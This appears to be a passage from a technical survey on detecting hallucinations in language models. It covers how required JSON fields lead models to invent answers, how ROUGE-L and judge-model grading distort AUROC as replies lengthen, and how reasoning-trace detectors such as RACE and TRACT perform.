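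Later work is more specific about the harm. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) argues that, with the reasoning held fixed, constraining only the answer generally improves it, because probability moves from invalid replies to valid ones. According to Reddy and colleagues, a constraint that applies from the first token can force the model to write a brace and a field name that it would otherwise have been unlikely to write. This unusual beginning then shifts the probabilities of the answer.

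In one example, a model must solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and reply with a one-field JSON record. The correct answer is 14, but constrained decoding produced 27, with a probability of 0.46. When the model first wrote an unconstrained draft and then filled in the record with the draft in view, it gave 14 with a probability near 1. On GSM8K, the same procedure raised a 1-billion-parameter model's share of replies that were both valid and correct from 15.2% to 39.0%.

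Reddy and colleagues measured accuracy but not detection, and the draft may well make detection harder. The final record mostly copies the draft's conclusion, so even a wrong conclusion could have a probability near 1. Welch and colleagues found the same problem after chain-of-thought prompting. A detector for such a pipeline should probably score the answer where it first appears in the draft, or compare the answers from several drafts.

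### Required fields and the option not to answer

Some questions cannot be answered from the material provided. A model writing prose can say so, but a schema with a required field may not allow it. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) gave thirteen models social-media posts with the number of likes and replies but none of the replies' text, and asked how people were reacting, so any definite claim about the reactions was unsupported. The models answered in prose, in JSON that allowed an "insufficient evidence" or null value for every field, or in JSON with required fields and no such value. The table shows how often seven of the models made up a reaction.

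| Model | Prose | JSON with a way out | JSON, all fields required |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% (39 of 53 replies refused the format) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% (all 40 refused the format) |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |

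The result for GPT-5.5 is not typical. Most of the open-weight models already invented reactions in at least 80% of their prose replies, which left little room for the schema to raise the rate. The study is also small, with about 40 trials per cell, and has a single author. Even so, GPT-5.5 invented reactions in all 40 of its trials with the schema, which puts the lower end of a 95% interval at about 91%, so chance cannot explain the change for that model.

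The type of field also mattered. In a second set of inputs, support tickets for untranscribed calls, GPT-5.5 had to choose the customer's mood from a list, and it invented a value in all 20 trials. It never invented a quotation, because that field accepted text and the model could write that no quotation was available.

Allowing a model to leave a field unanswered may not be enough to prevent invented values. Usman also ran five open-weight models under constrained decoding that permitted an "insufficient evidence" value or null. In about 200 trials, the models never used either option for the overall mood, the main themes or the sample reaction. By contrast, *Unveiling the Potential of Diffusion Large Language Model in Controllable Generation* (2025) reports that a null placeholder substantially reduced invented values. It studied diffusion models, which fill in many positions of a text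 over several steps instead of writing from left to right, and its prompt explained how to use the placeholder.

A required field turns replies that would have been abstentions into wrong answers that a detector must catch. Usman didn't test whether any confidence score identifies them. Agreement between samples would miss these errors if a model chose "mixed" every time. The renormalised probability of "mixed" would also leave out any probability the model gave to a refusal. If the schema permits "insufficient evidence", the probability of that value might be informative even when the model doesn't choose it, though this is untested. A checker that compares each field with the source document seems better suited to these cases, since a post without replies can't support a claim about the mood of its replies.

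Abstentions also complicate the comparison of two prompts. On NQ-Open, Llama-3.2-3B declined to answer 106 of 1,805 questions before fine-tuning on short answers and at most 3 after LoRA or the two related methods. Hu and colleagues dropped these replies from the evaluation, so some questions count only after fine-tuning, when the model answered them. The same can happen when a team moves from prose to required fields, so a fair comparison should report abstentions under each format and also calculate AUROC on the questions the model answered under both.

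## Grading errors that arise when answers get longer

Grading errors, like dropped abstentions, can distort an evaluation when the prompt changes. AUROC compares a detector's scores with correctness labels, and software usually produces those labels by comparing each reply with a short reference answer. If the software makes more mistakes on long replies, a prompt that lengthens the replies will change the measured AUROC even if the detector works as well as before.

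### How software grades an answer

Exact match counts a reply as correct only if it is identical to a reference answer, usually ignoring capitalization and punctuation. A looser version accepts any reply that contains the reference answer.

ROUGE-L, which was designed for assessing summaries, gives partial credit. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps. If that sequence has $L$ words, the reply $m$ and the reference $n$, then

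$$P=\frac{L}{m},\qquad R=\frac{L}{n},\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}=\frac{2L}{m+n}.$$

Researchers use a threshold to turn the F1 score into a label. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński et al., 2025) lists several detector studies that set the threshold at 0.5. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski et al., 2025) uses 0.3 and gives the example question "When was Pride and Prejudice written?", with the reference answer "1813". The table adds two shorter replies to the one in that example.

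| Reply | Words | Precision | Recall | F1 | Label at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1813 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Correct |
| It was published in 1813. | 5 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.33 | Correct |
| Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813. | 12 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.15 | Wrong |

All three replies give the right year, but a short wrong answer can score higher than the longest of them. In another example, the model answers "23 episodes" when the reference is "24 episodes". One of the two words matches, so the F1 score is 0.5 and the answer passes.

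A reply of $m$ words that contains the whole $n$-word reference reaches a threshold $t$ only if $m\le n(2-t)/t$. At a threshold of 0.3, the reply can have at most 5 words for a one-word reference and 11 for a two-word one. The step-by-step reply about Walter Matthau in the earlier example has 25 words, so it would score only 0.15 even with the right title, *The Kentuckian*.

Using recall alone removes the penalty for length, but it accepts a reply that lists several years as long as 1813 is among them.

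Embedding similarity compares meaning instead of word overlap. A neural network converts each text to a vector, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. This can help when the answer and the reference use different words, such as "elevation" and "relief". But when the answer is part of a paragraph, the vector also reflects the rest of the paragraph. Santilli and colleagues found that the labels depended heavily on the score threshold, and that the best threshold varied with the dataset and the wordiness of the replies.

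A judge model is a language model that reads the question, the reference and the reply, then judges the reply. Janiak and colleagues use GPT-4o-mini, which labels each reply "correct", "incorrect" or "refuse". They count refusals as hallucinations, although a model that declines to answer hasn't asserted anything false.

### Two labellings of the same answers

The two sets of labels that Cheng and colleagues used give very different estimates of how much CoT improves accuracy. For Llama-3.1-8B on HaluEval, the plain CoT prompt raised accuracy from 30.3% to 36.6% when answers were graded by text matching, but from 39.9% to 77.4% when they were graded by semantic similarity.

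Results from the other two CoT prompts make the second increase hard to believe. All three prompts had accuracies between 36.0% and 37.0% by text matching. By semantic similarity, accuracy was 78.1% with Minimum Reasoning Path Prompting but only 38.9% with Least-to-Most prompting. It seems unlikely that two of the prompts nearly doubled the number of right answers while the third added none. More likely, the wording or length of the replies affected the similarity scores. PopQA shows the same pattern, with accuracies of 33% to 35% by text matching and 65%, 68% and 47% by semantic similarity.

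Cheng and colleagues checked their labels against two people's verdicts on 150 answers. The rank correlations were 0.690 for exact match, 0.656 for ROUGE-L and 0.683 for semantic similarity. They consider this reliable, but if half the answers were right and mistakes were equally common in both directions, a correlation of 0.69 between two sets of right-or-wrong labels would mean that about 15% of the labels disagreed. The check also pools the prompts, so it can't show whether one kind of reply gets worse labels.

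The main result depends on which labels are used. In the published breakdown for seven detectors, CoT lowered AUROC in 221 of 336 comparisons (66%) when answers were graded with text labels and in 177 (53%) with semantic labels. Counting directly from the AUROC tables gives 224 and 185. The next table splits that recount by detector and adds stated confidence.

| Detector | Declines, text labels | Declines, semantic labels |
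|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 41 of 48 | 27 of 48 |
| Sharpness | 41 of 48 | 28 of 48 |
| SelfCheckGPT-Prompt | 40 of 48 | 29 of 48 |
| SelfCheckGPT-NLI | 37 of 48 | 21 of 48 |
| Hidden score | 26 of 48 | 27 of 48 |
| EigenScore | 21 of 48 | 29 of 48 |
| Attention score | 18 of 48 | 24 of 48 |
| Stated confidence | 22 of 27 | 20 of 27 |

EigenScore looks much more robust to CoT than perplexity when text labels are used, but it declines slightly more often than perplexity under semantic labels. Only stated confidence declines in most comparisons by a wide margin under both labellings, so its loss is the most credible of the eight.

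Changing only the labels sometimes reverses the result. For the small DeepSeek model on TriviaQA, plain CoT lowered the AUROC of perplexity from 0.542 to 0.514 with text labels but raised it from 0.516 to 0.659 with semantic labels. Neither type of label has been shown to be accurate on CoT replies, so the true number of declines in AUROC is unknown.

### A change of prompt measured with two graders

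Janiak and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison because one of their graders is a judge model. They put about 11,600 questions from NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD to Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The prompt asked for an answer "as briefly as possible", either with no examples or with five examples that had very short answers such as "Paris". The table shows accuracy without the examples and then with them.

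| Model and dataset | ROUGE-L | Judge model |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, NQ-Open | 7.8% → 20.9% | 39.0% → 35.8% |
| Mistral, SQuAD | 5.8% → 16.0% | 25.3% → 22.6% |
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 29.0% → 53.8% | 64.8% → 69.7% |
| Llama, NQ-Open | 24.2% → 28.1% | 43.2% → 29.2% |
| Llama, SQuAD | 20.2% → 22.0% | 25.0% → 18.3% |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 58.8% → 63.7% | 71.1% → 69.4% |

Adding examples to the prompt raised accuracy in all six cases when ROUGE-L graded the answers, but lowered it in five of the six when the judge did. Without examples, Mistral's answers were often long even though the prompt asked for brevity, so ROUGE-L marked many correct ones wrong. For Llama on NQ-Open, most of the drop in accuracy under the judge probably comes from refusals, which rose from 139 to 692 out of 3,610.

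The measured effect of the examples on the detectors also differs between the two graders. The next table gives AUROC without and then with the examples, averaged over the three datasets. Length-normalised entropy is the entropy of the sampled answers, with each answer's log-probability divided by its length. The detectors in the last two rows use only the number of tokens.

| Score | Mistral, ROUGE-L | Mistral, judge | Llama, ROUGE-L | Llama, judge |
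|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.737 → 0.777 | 0.570 → 0.635 | 0.715 → 0.783 | 0.725 → 0.784 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.679 → 0.754 | 0.633 → 0.659 | 0.547 → 0.738 | 0.617 → 0.759 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.782 → 0.750 | 0.712 → 0.732 | 0.751 → 0.742 | 0.760 → 0.773 |
| EigenScore | 0.817 → 0.760 | 0.656 → 0.694 | 0.763 → 0.761 | 0.686 → 0.746 |
| Length of the reply | 0.908 → 0.865 | 0.644 → 0.693 | 0.790 → 0.692 | 0.643 → 0.671 |
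| Mean length of ten samples | 0.864 → 0.821 | 0.645 → 0.713 | 0.780 → 0.731 | 0.680 → 0.721 |

Semantic entropy and EigenScore both improved with the examples when evaluated against the judge's labels. A team that relied on ROUGE-L would conclude that the examples made both detectors worse for both models.

The paper's most quoted figure is a 45.9% drop in perplexity's AUROC, for Mistral on NQ-Open without examples. The AUROC is 0.852 with ROUGE-L labels and 0.584 with the judge's labels. The difference of 0.268 is 45.9% of the lower value, but percentage drops are usually calculated from the higher value, which gives 31%. The loss is more serious when measured from chance (0.5), because perplexity keeps only about a quarter of its margin above that level.

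Even the AUROC of 0.852 may not mean that perplexity worked as intended. For Mistral, perplexity tended to be lower on longer replies (a correlation of −0.42), and ROUGE-L tends to mark longer replies as wrong. Replies marked wrong would therefore probably have lower perplexity, but the detector assumes they have higher perplexity. None of the 216 AUROCs in the full results is below 0.5, so the direction of each score (whether high or low values indicate a wrong answer) was probably chosen after the labels were known, as in Cheng and colleagues' tables.

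To validate the judge, three people graded 200 of Mistral's NQ-Open answers. They found that 74% of the answers the judge marked as hallucinations were wrong, compared with only 40% of those ROUGE-L marked. These percentages don't apply to ordinary answers, because Janiak and colleagues deliberately selected cases where the judge and ROUGE-L disagreed. The sample must also contain some agreements, since each method caught 95.7% of the wrong answers, which would be impossible if their verdicts always differed. The results favour the judge over ROUGE-L, but also show that the judge rejected a fair number of right answers in difficult cases.

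### Why a shared dependence on length inflates a score

Labelling errors don't always favour one detector over another. Santilli and colleagues work out what happens when the errors are unrelated to the detector's score, among right answers and wrong answers separately. Let $a$ be the share of answers labelled correct that really are correct, and $b$ the share labelled wrong that really are wrong. Their formula simplifies to

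$$\text{measured AUROC}-0.5=(a+b-1)\,(\text{true AUROC}-0.5).$$

Every detector's lead over chance shrinks by the same factor, so the ranking of detectors survives as long as $a+b$ is greater than 1.

Measured AUROCs can't be compared between prompts if the grader makes more errors under one of them. Suppose a detector has a true AUROC of 0.80 under both prompts. On short answers, 95% of each kind of label are right, so the measured value is 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.77. On long answers, the grader rejects more right answers, so the share of "incorrect" labels that are right, $b$, drops to 0.70 and the measured value is 0.5 + 0.65 × 0.3, or 0.695. The new prompt seems to have lowered the detector's AUROC by 0.075, but the whole drop comes from the extra labeling errors.

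If the errors depend on something the detector also measures, the ranking of detectors can change too. Suppose there are 100 replies, 50 short and 50 long, and half of each group is correct. Length is then unrelated to correctness, so a detector that flags long replies has a true AUROC of 0.5. Now suppose the grader marks every long reply as wrong. It labels 25 replies as correct, all short, and 75 as wrong, 50 of them long. When each reply labelled wrong is paired with each one labelled correct, the wrong one is longer in two thirds of the pairs, and the rest are ties. Ties count as half, so the measured AUROC is 2/3 + 1/6, or 0.83.

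A second detector ignores length and flags 80% of the wrong replies and 20% of the correct ones, so its true AUROC is 0.80. Under the faulty labels, 25 of the 75 replies marked wrong are really correct, so the detector appears to flag only 60% of the wrong replies. Its measured AUROC falls to 0.70, below that of the useless detector. If a prompt made all 100 replies short, the measured AUROC would return to 0.5 for the useless detector and 0.80 for this one.

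Several detectors' scores vary with length. Janiak and colleagues found correlations of 0.83 (Llama) and 0.89 (Mistral) between length and EigenScore, compared with 0.44 and 0.63 for semantic entropy. This may be why EigenScore lost more AUROC than semantic entropy when the judge replaced ROUGE-L. Sequence probability also depends on length. ROUGE-L labels make a score that falls as replies get longer look worse than it is.

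Janiak and colleagues also lengthened Mistral's replies by repeating sentences. On NQ-Open, the AUROC measured with ROUGE-L rose from 0.852 to 0.935 after one repetition and to 0.964 after four. The repetition added no information and only pushed more correct answers below the ROUGE-L threshold.

Trained probes could learn the same bias. If the training labels mark long answers as wrong, a probe can fit them by learning to recognise length, and it will score well on a test set labelled the same way. Santilli and colleagues found that the ranking of probes against other detectors changed dramatically depending on the grader.

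### How well length alone detects errors

With ROUGE-L labels and no examples in the prompt, the length of Mistral's reply had an average AUROC of 0.908, well above every proper detector in the table. With the judge's labels, its AUROC was 0.644, still better than perplexity and nearly equal to EigenScore. When the prompt included examples, the mean length of ten samples reached 0.713 for Mistral, close to semantic entropy's 0.732. For Llama, length trailed the best detectors by about 0.06.

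Janiak and colleagues suggest that wrong answers are longer because the model adds context to keep an invented answer coherent, and because one error leads to others. Refusals are a simpler explanation for part of the effect. The judge counts them as wrong, and a sentence such as "I don't have enough information to answer this question" is much longer than "Paris". With the examples, refusals made up about 27% of Llama's wrong answers on NQ-Open but about 5% of Mistral's, so they can't explain much of the result for Mistral.

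Santilli and colleagues reached a different conclusion about length. They tested eight detection methods on four models of about 7 billion parameters and four question-answering datasets, and graded the answers in seven ways. Answer length, measured in tokens or characters, performed competitively when the labels came from word overlap or embeddings, but ranked last when judge models provided the labels.

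The prompts may explain the disagreement. Santilli and colleagues asked for "a single brief but complete sentence", which leaves little variation in length. Janiak and colleagues asked for the shortest possible answer, and models that don't always follow that instruction produce a mixture of single words and paragraphs. If so, how well answer length detects hallucinations depends on the prompt. That makes length too unreliable to use as a warning sign in an application, but a detector that does no better than length under a given prompt adds little.

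### How far to trust a judge model

Santilli and colleagues had four people grade each of 450 answers by Qwen2.5-7B. The two judges that agreed with them best were a prompted 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and AlignScore, a smaller model trained to check whether two texts are consistent. ROUGE-L recall, with the requirement that every reference word appear, came third. Among answers on which all four people agreed, the judges' verdicts did not seem to depend on length.

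This result is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out a bias on replies of several paragraphs. The answers were single sentences, and excluding those the annotators disagreed on removed the hardest cases.

The same caution applies to *Small Updates, Big Doubts*, which reports that GPT-5-mini agreed with a panel of five annotators on 99% of 100 TriviaQA answers. With the ordinary prompt, the study's Llama model averaged about 7 tokens per answer on TriviaQA. Comparing a name with a reference name is easy, and it involves none of the problems of long answers, such as finding the answer among other claims or deciding how to grade a response that changes its answer. The sample is also small, so the 95% interval for the agreement rate extends down to about 94.6%. The study also found over 97% agreement among three judge models, but judges can agree because they make the same mistakes.

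Longer answers also make "correct" harder to define. Santilli and colleagues told their annotators to accept extra detail unless it contradicted the reference, and not to use their own knowledge. Under these rules, a paragraph that names *The Kentuckian* as Matthau's first film and then invents a prize for it counts as correct. If a detector flags the paragraph because of the prize, that counts as a false alarm even though the prize is a hallucination. Longer replies contain more claims that the reference doesn't cover. Comparisons of short and long formats should therefore label the same thing under both prompts, either the answer span alone or every claim.

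None of these validation studies tested whether visible reasoning affects the judge's grades. Convincing reasoning might lead the judge to accept a wrong answer, even with the reference in view. This would be especially misleading for detectors based on stated confidence. Santilli and colleagues suggest that writing style could influence both the judge and the stated confidence. If the appeal to IMDb and Wikipedia in the Matthau case also led a judge to accept the wrong film, the evaluation would count a confident wrong answer as correct and overrate the detector. Santilli and colleagues warn of a similar problem when the same model is both the judge and part of the detector.

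A team can check whether the surrounding reasoning affects a judge's verdict without collecting new human labels, by giving the judge the same final answer with and without that reasoning and counting how often the verdict changes. Since the answer is the same, each change means that one of the two verdicts is wrong. Human labels are still necessary to find mistakes that the judge makes both times, and the human-labeled sample should include enough replies from each prompt to estimate a separate error rate for each. Labeling long texts takes more work. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) attributes the shortage of benchmarks with long source documents partly to the difficulty of annotating long material, and reports that noisy labels reduce detection performance.

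## Reasoning models that think before they answer

A long reply is hard to grade when the answer is mixed in with other claims. Reasoning models keep the answer separate because developers train them, with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, to write a reasoning trace first and then the final answer. The trace can run to thousands of tokens, with false starts, checks and revised conclusions, while the answer may be a single name. The grader needs only the answer, but a detector can score the answer, the trace or both.

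### What an application can see and control

Unlike an ordinary model, a reasoning model produces a reasoning trace even when the prompt doesn't ask for one. Many providers let the user cap the trace's length in tokens, called a thinking budget, or choose between low, medium and high effort. Changing that setting changes the output even if the prompt stays the same, so a detector tested at one setting may not be valid at another.

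Some providers return the whole reasoning trace, while others return a summary or nothing. Token probabilities are also scarce. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* reported in 2025 that the leading closed reasoning models generally didn't provide the logits from which these probabilities are calculated. When Wang, Su and colleagues tested detectors on DeepSeek-R1 for *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (2026), they could not run three of their baselines because the model's official API gave no output probabilities, even though its weights are public. Providers can change what they return at any time, so a team should check the documentation for the exact model it uses.

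If the trace is hidden, an application can still compare sampled answers, ask for a stated confidence or check the answer against a source. A summary of the trace is a new format for a detector developed on full traces, because it may leave out the abandoned ideas and "maybes" that some trace-based detectors rely on.

Probabilities alone would not solve the problem either. A 4-token answer after a 2,000-token trace is only 0.2% of the reply, and the trace may have made those four tokens nearly certain, as happens with chain-of-thought prompts.

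### Switching off the thinking in a small DeepSeek model

The fourth model that Cheng and colleagues tested, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, is a Llama model trained to imitate the reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. For the condition without reasoning, they forced its reply to begin with an empty thinking block and then let it continue. Reasoning lowered AUROC relative to this condition in 114 of 168 comparisons (68%), versus 60% for the other three models. The result again depended on the choice of labels, as AUROC fell in 67 of 84 comparisons with text labels and 47 of 84 with semantic labels.

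These are the AUROCs on TriviaQA with the empty block and then with the plain "think about it step by step" prompt.

| Detector | Text labels | Semantic labels |
|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT-NLI | 0.713 → 0.541 | 0.602 → 0.534 |
| SelfCheckGPT-Prompt | 0.735 → 0.626 | 0.560 → 0.516 |
| EigenScore | 0.572 → 0.526 | 0.526 → 0.603 |
| Perplexity | 0.542 → 0.514 | 0.516 → 0.659 |
| Hidden score | 0.536 → 0.536 | 0.586 → 0.571 |
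| Attention score | 0.532 → 0.650 | 0.516 → 0.535 |

Only the two versions of SelfCheckGPT clearly get worse under both kinds of label. The text-label result for SelfCheckGPT-NLI also varies little across the three step-by-step prompts (0.541 to 0.557). Accuracy by text matching hardly changed, from 61.8% to 63.2%, so the model did not simply stop making the errors that were easy to detect.

The baseline is odd, however, because an empty thinking block is itself an unusual format for a model trained to fill it. On the ARC-Challenge questions in the pilot experiment, the model got 67.4% right with thinking disabled and 87.9% with it enabled. The ordinary Llama-3.1-8B got 90.5% right without any reasoning. The "before" figures therefore measure the detector on an impaired model. Qwen3 would make a fairer test because it supports both modes. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) note in *Reasoning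 Models Better Express Their Confidence* that an empty block switches off Qwen3's thinking.

Another problem is that the "after" figures combine the model's own thinking with a prompt that asks for reasoning, so the experiment never tests the model's thinking with a prompt that only asks the question.

The low score for SelfCheckGPT-NLI may also be due more to how it was applied than to the model. Wang and colleagues ran the same detector on the same model and dataset, with thinking enabled, and got an AUROC of 0.768. They compared only the final answers and used a judge model for the labels. Cheng and colleagues don't specify whether they included the trace in their comparison. If they did, the entailment classifier had to compare long arguments. The prompts and the number of samples also differed, so we can't attribute the gap of 0.23 to one cause, but SelfCheckGPT clearly can work on this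 model.

The option probabilities from the pilot are more worrying. On ARC-Challenge, the reasoning model's entropy over the options (×100) fell from 67.7 to 4.9. That made it more certain than Llama-3.1-8B after chain-of-thought prompting (6.6), even though it was wrong more often than Llama, which got 97.7% right.

Thinking can raise the error rate too. On TruthfulQA, plain CoT lowered the share of the DeepSeek model's answers rated truthful from 56.2% to 21.2%, while the share rated informative rose from 94.9% to 97.9%. The size of the fall is doubtful because the rater was a small model fine-tuned on TruthfulQA's own examples, and it may not rate this model's replies accurately. But *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites two other evaluations that consistently found more hallucination in reasoning models, on sets that include TriviaQA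 and SimpleQA.

### RACE: comparing the reasoning as well as the answers

A detector that compares final answers misses an error that every sample repeats. Wang and colleagues give an example from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts: "Robert Smith founded the multinational company headquartered in what city?" Three of four outputs from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrongly named New York. In one trace, the model credited Smith with founding the bank Smith Barney. In another, it connected him with the advertising agency Ogilvy, and in a third it wavered between Procter & Gamble and "Smith & Nance". The answers agree because New York is a likely headquarters for almost any company the model might invent.

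The detector RACE (Reasoning and Answer Consistency Evaluation) checks the traces for this disagreement. It uses one main output, which the model generates by always choosing the most probable token, and five sampled outputs. It splits each output into a trace and an answer, and an extractor then reduces each trace to the few steps needed to reach its answer.

The extractor is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which Wang and colleagues trained on examples built from another question-answering dataset. A DeepSeek model wrote the traces, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model summarised each one several times. The researchers discarded summaries that didn't lead to the right answer and kept the most concise of the rest. They also required an entailment classifier to give a probability of at least 0.9 that the summary followed from the trace.

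RACE then computes four scores, each meant to be higher for a hallucination.

1. **Reasoning consistency.** For each step $c_j$ of the main chain, a classifier estimates the probability $\delta(c_j,C_i)$ that sample $i$'s chain $C_i$ contradicts it. The score is
$$S_{CC}=\sum_j w_j\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\delta(c_j,C_i),$$
where the weights $w_j$ sum to one and reflect how much attention the answer's tokens give to each step. The extractor supplies the attention values, so RACE needs no access to the original model's internals.
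2. **Answer uncertainty.** This is an existing detector called SINdex. It sorts the answers into clusters, multiplies each cluster's share $p_l$ by the average cosine similarity $s_l$ of the answers in it, and computes $S_{AA}=-\sum_l p_l s_l\log(p_l s_l)$.
3. **Alignment.** The extractor reads the question and the main chain, followed by each sampled answer. $S_{CA}$ is the average entropy of its token predictions over those answers, which is high if the main reasoning doesn't make them predictable.
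4. **Coherence.** $S_{Coh}$ is the share of names and other entities in the main trace that are missing from the extracted steps. Many missing entities suggest that the model considered and dropped many ideas.

The final score is the unweighted sum of the four scores. Suppose, in an invented version of the New York case, that all five samples agree on the city, with an average similarity of 0.95. Then $S_{AA}$ is 0.05. The main chain has two steps, "Smith founded Smith Barney" and "Smith Barney is in New York", with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. If the samples contradict these steps with average probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3, $S_{CC}$ is 0.60. With an alignment score of 0.10 and 5 of 8 entities missing, the total is 1.375. A second question with the same answer similarity and alignment score, but a contradiction score of 0.05 and 2 of 8 entities missing, would score 0.45, although SINdex alone could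 not distinguish it from the first.

The method counts only contradictions, so two different but compatible routes to the same answer should not raise the score much. Conflicting guesses that lead to a correct answer would raise it, and the evaluation would count this as a false alarm because the labels apply to the answer, not the reasoning.

Wang and colleagues derive the sum from an identity for the uncertainty about the reasoning $R$ and the answer $A$ to a question $Q$:

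$$H(R,A\mid Q)=H(R\mid Q)+H(A\mid Q)-I(R;A\mid Q).$$

The last term, the mutual information, measures how much knowing the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the answer. RACE uses $S_{CA}$ in place of $-I$, but $S_{CA}$ more closely resembles $H(A\mid Q,R)$, the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the reasoning is known. $H(R\mid Q)$ and $H(A\mid Q,R)$ already add up to the joint entropy, so RACE's sum counts some of the uncertainty about the answer twice. The four scores also have different ranges. The identity is therefore best seen as motivation for RACE, and the case for using it depends on its results.

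### How much RACE gains

Wang and colleagues tested seven reasoning models on TriviaQA, NQ-Open, SQuAD and HotpotQA. RACE had a higher AUROC than the best baseline in 27 of the 28 model-dataset combinations, with an average advantage of 0.030 over all 28. The exception was the 32-billion-parameter QwQ on SQuAD, where RACE scored 0.774 and semantic entropy scored 0.803.

They also ran an ordinary model, Qwen2.5-14B, with the bare question and with "Think step by step", so this is another controlled test of a prompt change. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the four datasets. The embedding score measures how similar the vectors of the sampled answers are.

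| Detector | Qwen2.5-14B, direct | Qwen2.5-14B, step by step | Qwen3-14B, thinking | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.750 | 0.689 | 0.666 | 0.521 |
| P(True) | 0.772 | 0.751 | 0.591 | 0.480 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.746 | 0.764 | 0.621 | 0.586 |
| SelfCheckGPT-NLI | 0.619 | 0.764 | 0.751 | 0.739 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.759 | 0.759 | 0.768 | 0.759 |
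| SINdex | 0.775 | 0.795 | 0.783 | 0.757 |
| RACE | 0.798 | 0.822 | 0.809 | 0.804 |

The first three detectors use the model's output probabilities, and all three do much worse on the two reasoning models. The others compare the text of the samples and hold up well. Semantic entropy also clusters the samples, as SINdex does, so its weakness here probably comes from weighting the clusters by probability, though the two clustering methods also differ. SelfCheckGPT may gain so much under the step-by-step prompt because it compared different parts of the replies: the whole output counted as the answer in direct replies, whereas step-by-step replies had a separate conclusion.

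Unlike Cheng and colleagues' tables, these show reversals, because some of the AUROCs behind the averages are below 0.5. On TriviaQA, P(True) scored 0.834 for the 9-billion-parameter GLM-Z1 but 0.410 for the DeepSeek model in the last column. An application that switched from GLM-Z1 to that DeepSeek model without retesting would have tended to rate wrong answers as slightly more reliable than right ones.

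RACE's advantage is only partly due to reading traces. It beats SINdex by an average of 0.036 across the reasoning models, but also by 0.023 on direct replies from Qwen2.5-14B, which have no separate trace. On HotpotQA, dropping the reasoning-consistency score lowered performance by an average of 0.026 over five models, while dropping any of the other three scores lowered it by less than 0.01. The coherence score alone was close to useless, with AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.57.

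Extraction matters more than the refinements. When Wang and colleagues skipped it and ran RACE on the raw traces, AUROC fell for every reasoning model on every dataset, for example from 0.783 to 0.708 for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on SQuAD. A score based only on contradictions between raw traces often did little better than chance. Most of what a model writes while thinking seems to be noise for hallucination detection.

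Two choices limit how far the results apply. The evaluation capped outputs at 2,048 tokens and dropped main outputs in which the reasoning was unfinished at that point. This removed the longest traces, which probably belong to the hardest questions. All four datasets test factual knowledge, so the results don't show how well RACE would work on mathematics or code.

In a test on one GPU, the method took 49% longer than generating a single reply, including the time to generate its samples in a batch and score them. SINdex took about 40% longer. A customer of a commercial API would probably pay for six traces instead of one. Tuning the four weights on a fifth of the data raised AUROC by 0.032 and 0.045 for two models on NQ-Open, but by only 0.004 and 0.013 on HotpotQA. The best weights differed each time, so a team would need labelled examples from its own application to find them.

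### Whether a trace detector reads the reasoning

RACE gives its extractor the final answer and asks for the steps that lead to it, so the extracted chain will often end by stating the answer. If two samples reach different answers, their last steps contradict each other, and the reasoning-consistency score rises even if the earlier steps are identical. Some of the signal credited to the reasoning could therefore come from disagreement between answers. The New York example shows that the score can also detect problems in the reasoning itself, but an average AUROC doesn't show how often it does. Calculating AUROC only on questions where all the sampled answers agree would show how well the score works without answer disagreement.

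Zollicoffer and Vu (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, propose two general tests for the same problem. FORCE replaces every final answer with the correct one and leaves the trace unchanged. REMOVE deletes the steps that announce the answer and keeps the rest. If a detector's performance changes substantially under these edits, it was relying on the answer rather than the steps before it. They conclude that traces contain a usable signal, but current detectors fail to separate it from cues at the end.

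If the goal is only to catch wrong answers, a detector can reasonably use the answer. This becomes a problem when a new prompt changes how the model states its conclusion, or when the application stops receiving the text that contains that statement.

Zollicoffer and Vu's own detector, TRACT, needs no hidden states. It uses trends in hedging, changes in step length, and how far the vocabulary of several responses converges. They report that it matches or beats existing baselines on unedited traces and remains robust when they control for the answer cues. These features take little compute, but they depend on a model's writing style. A prompt that asks for terse reasoning, or a provider that shows only a summary, could change all three without affecting whether the answer is right.

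*Reasoning Denoiser* (Fang, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, 2026) finds that irrelevant and repeated steps in the reasoning trace substantially degrade detection. Its method, REDE, learns to filter out these steps and passes the rest to whichever detector the user prefers. This agrees with the finding that RACE works better on extracted steps.

Detecting hallucinations from hidden states presents a similar difficulty. *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping* (2026) compared detection at each layer for the same Qwen3-8B answers, with and without the reasoning trace in the model's context. The results were mixed, and including the trace sometimes made detection worse. Because the answers were the same, those losses cannot be explained by reasoning leaving behind errors that are harder to detect. The paper warns that a probe may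 overfit to superficial patterns in the trace. This would be a particular risk for a probe used with a different prompt.

### Stated confidence after trained reasoning

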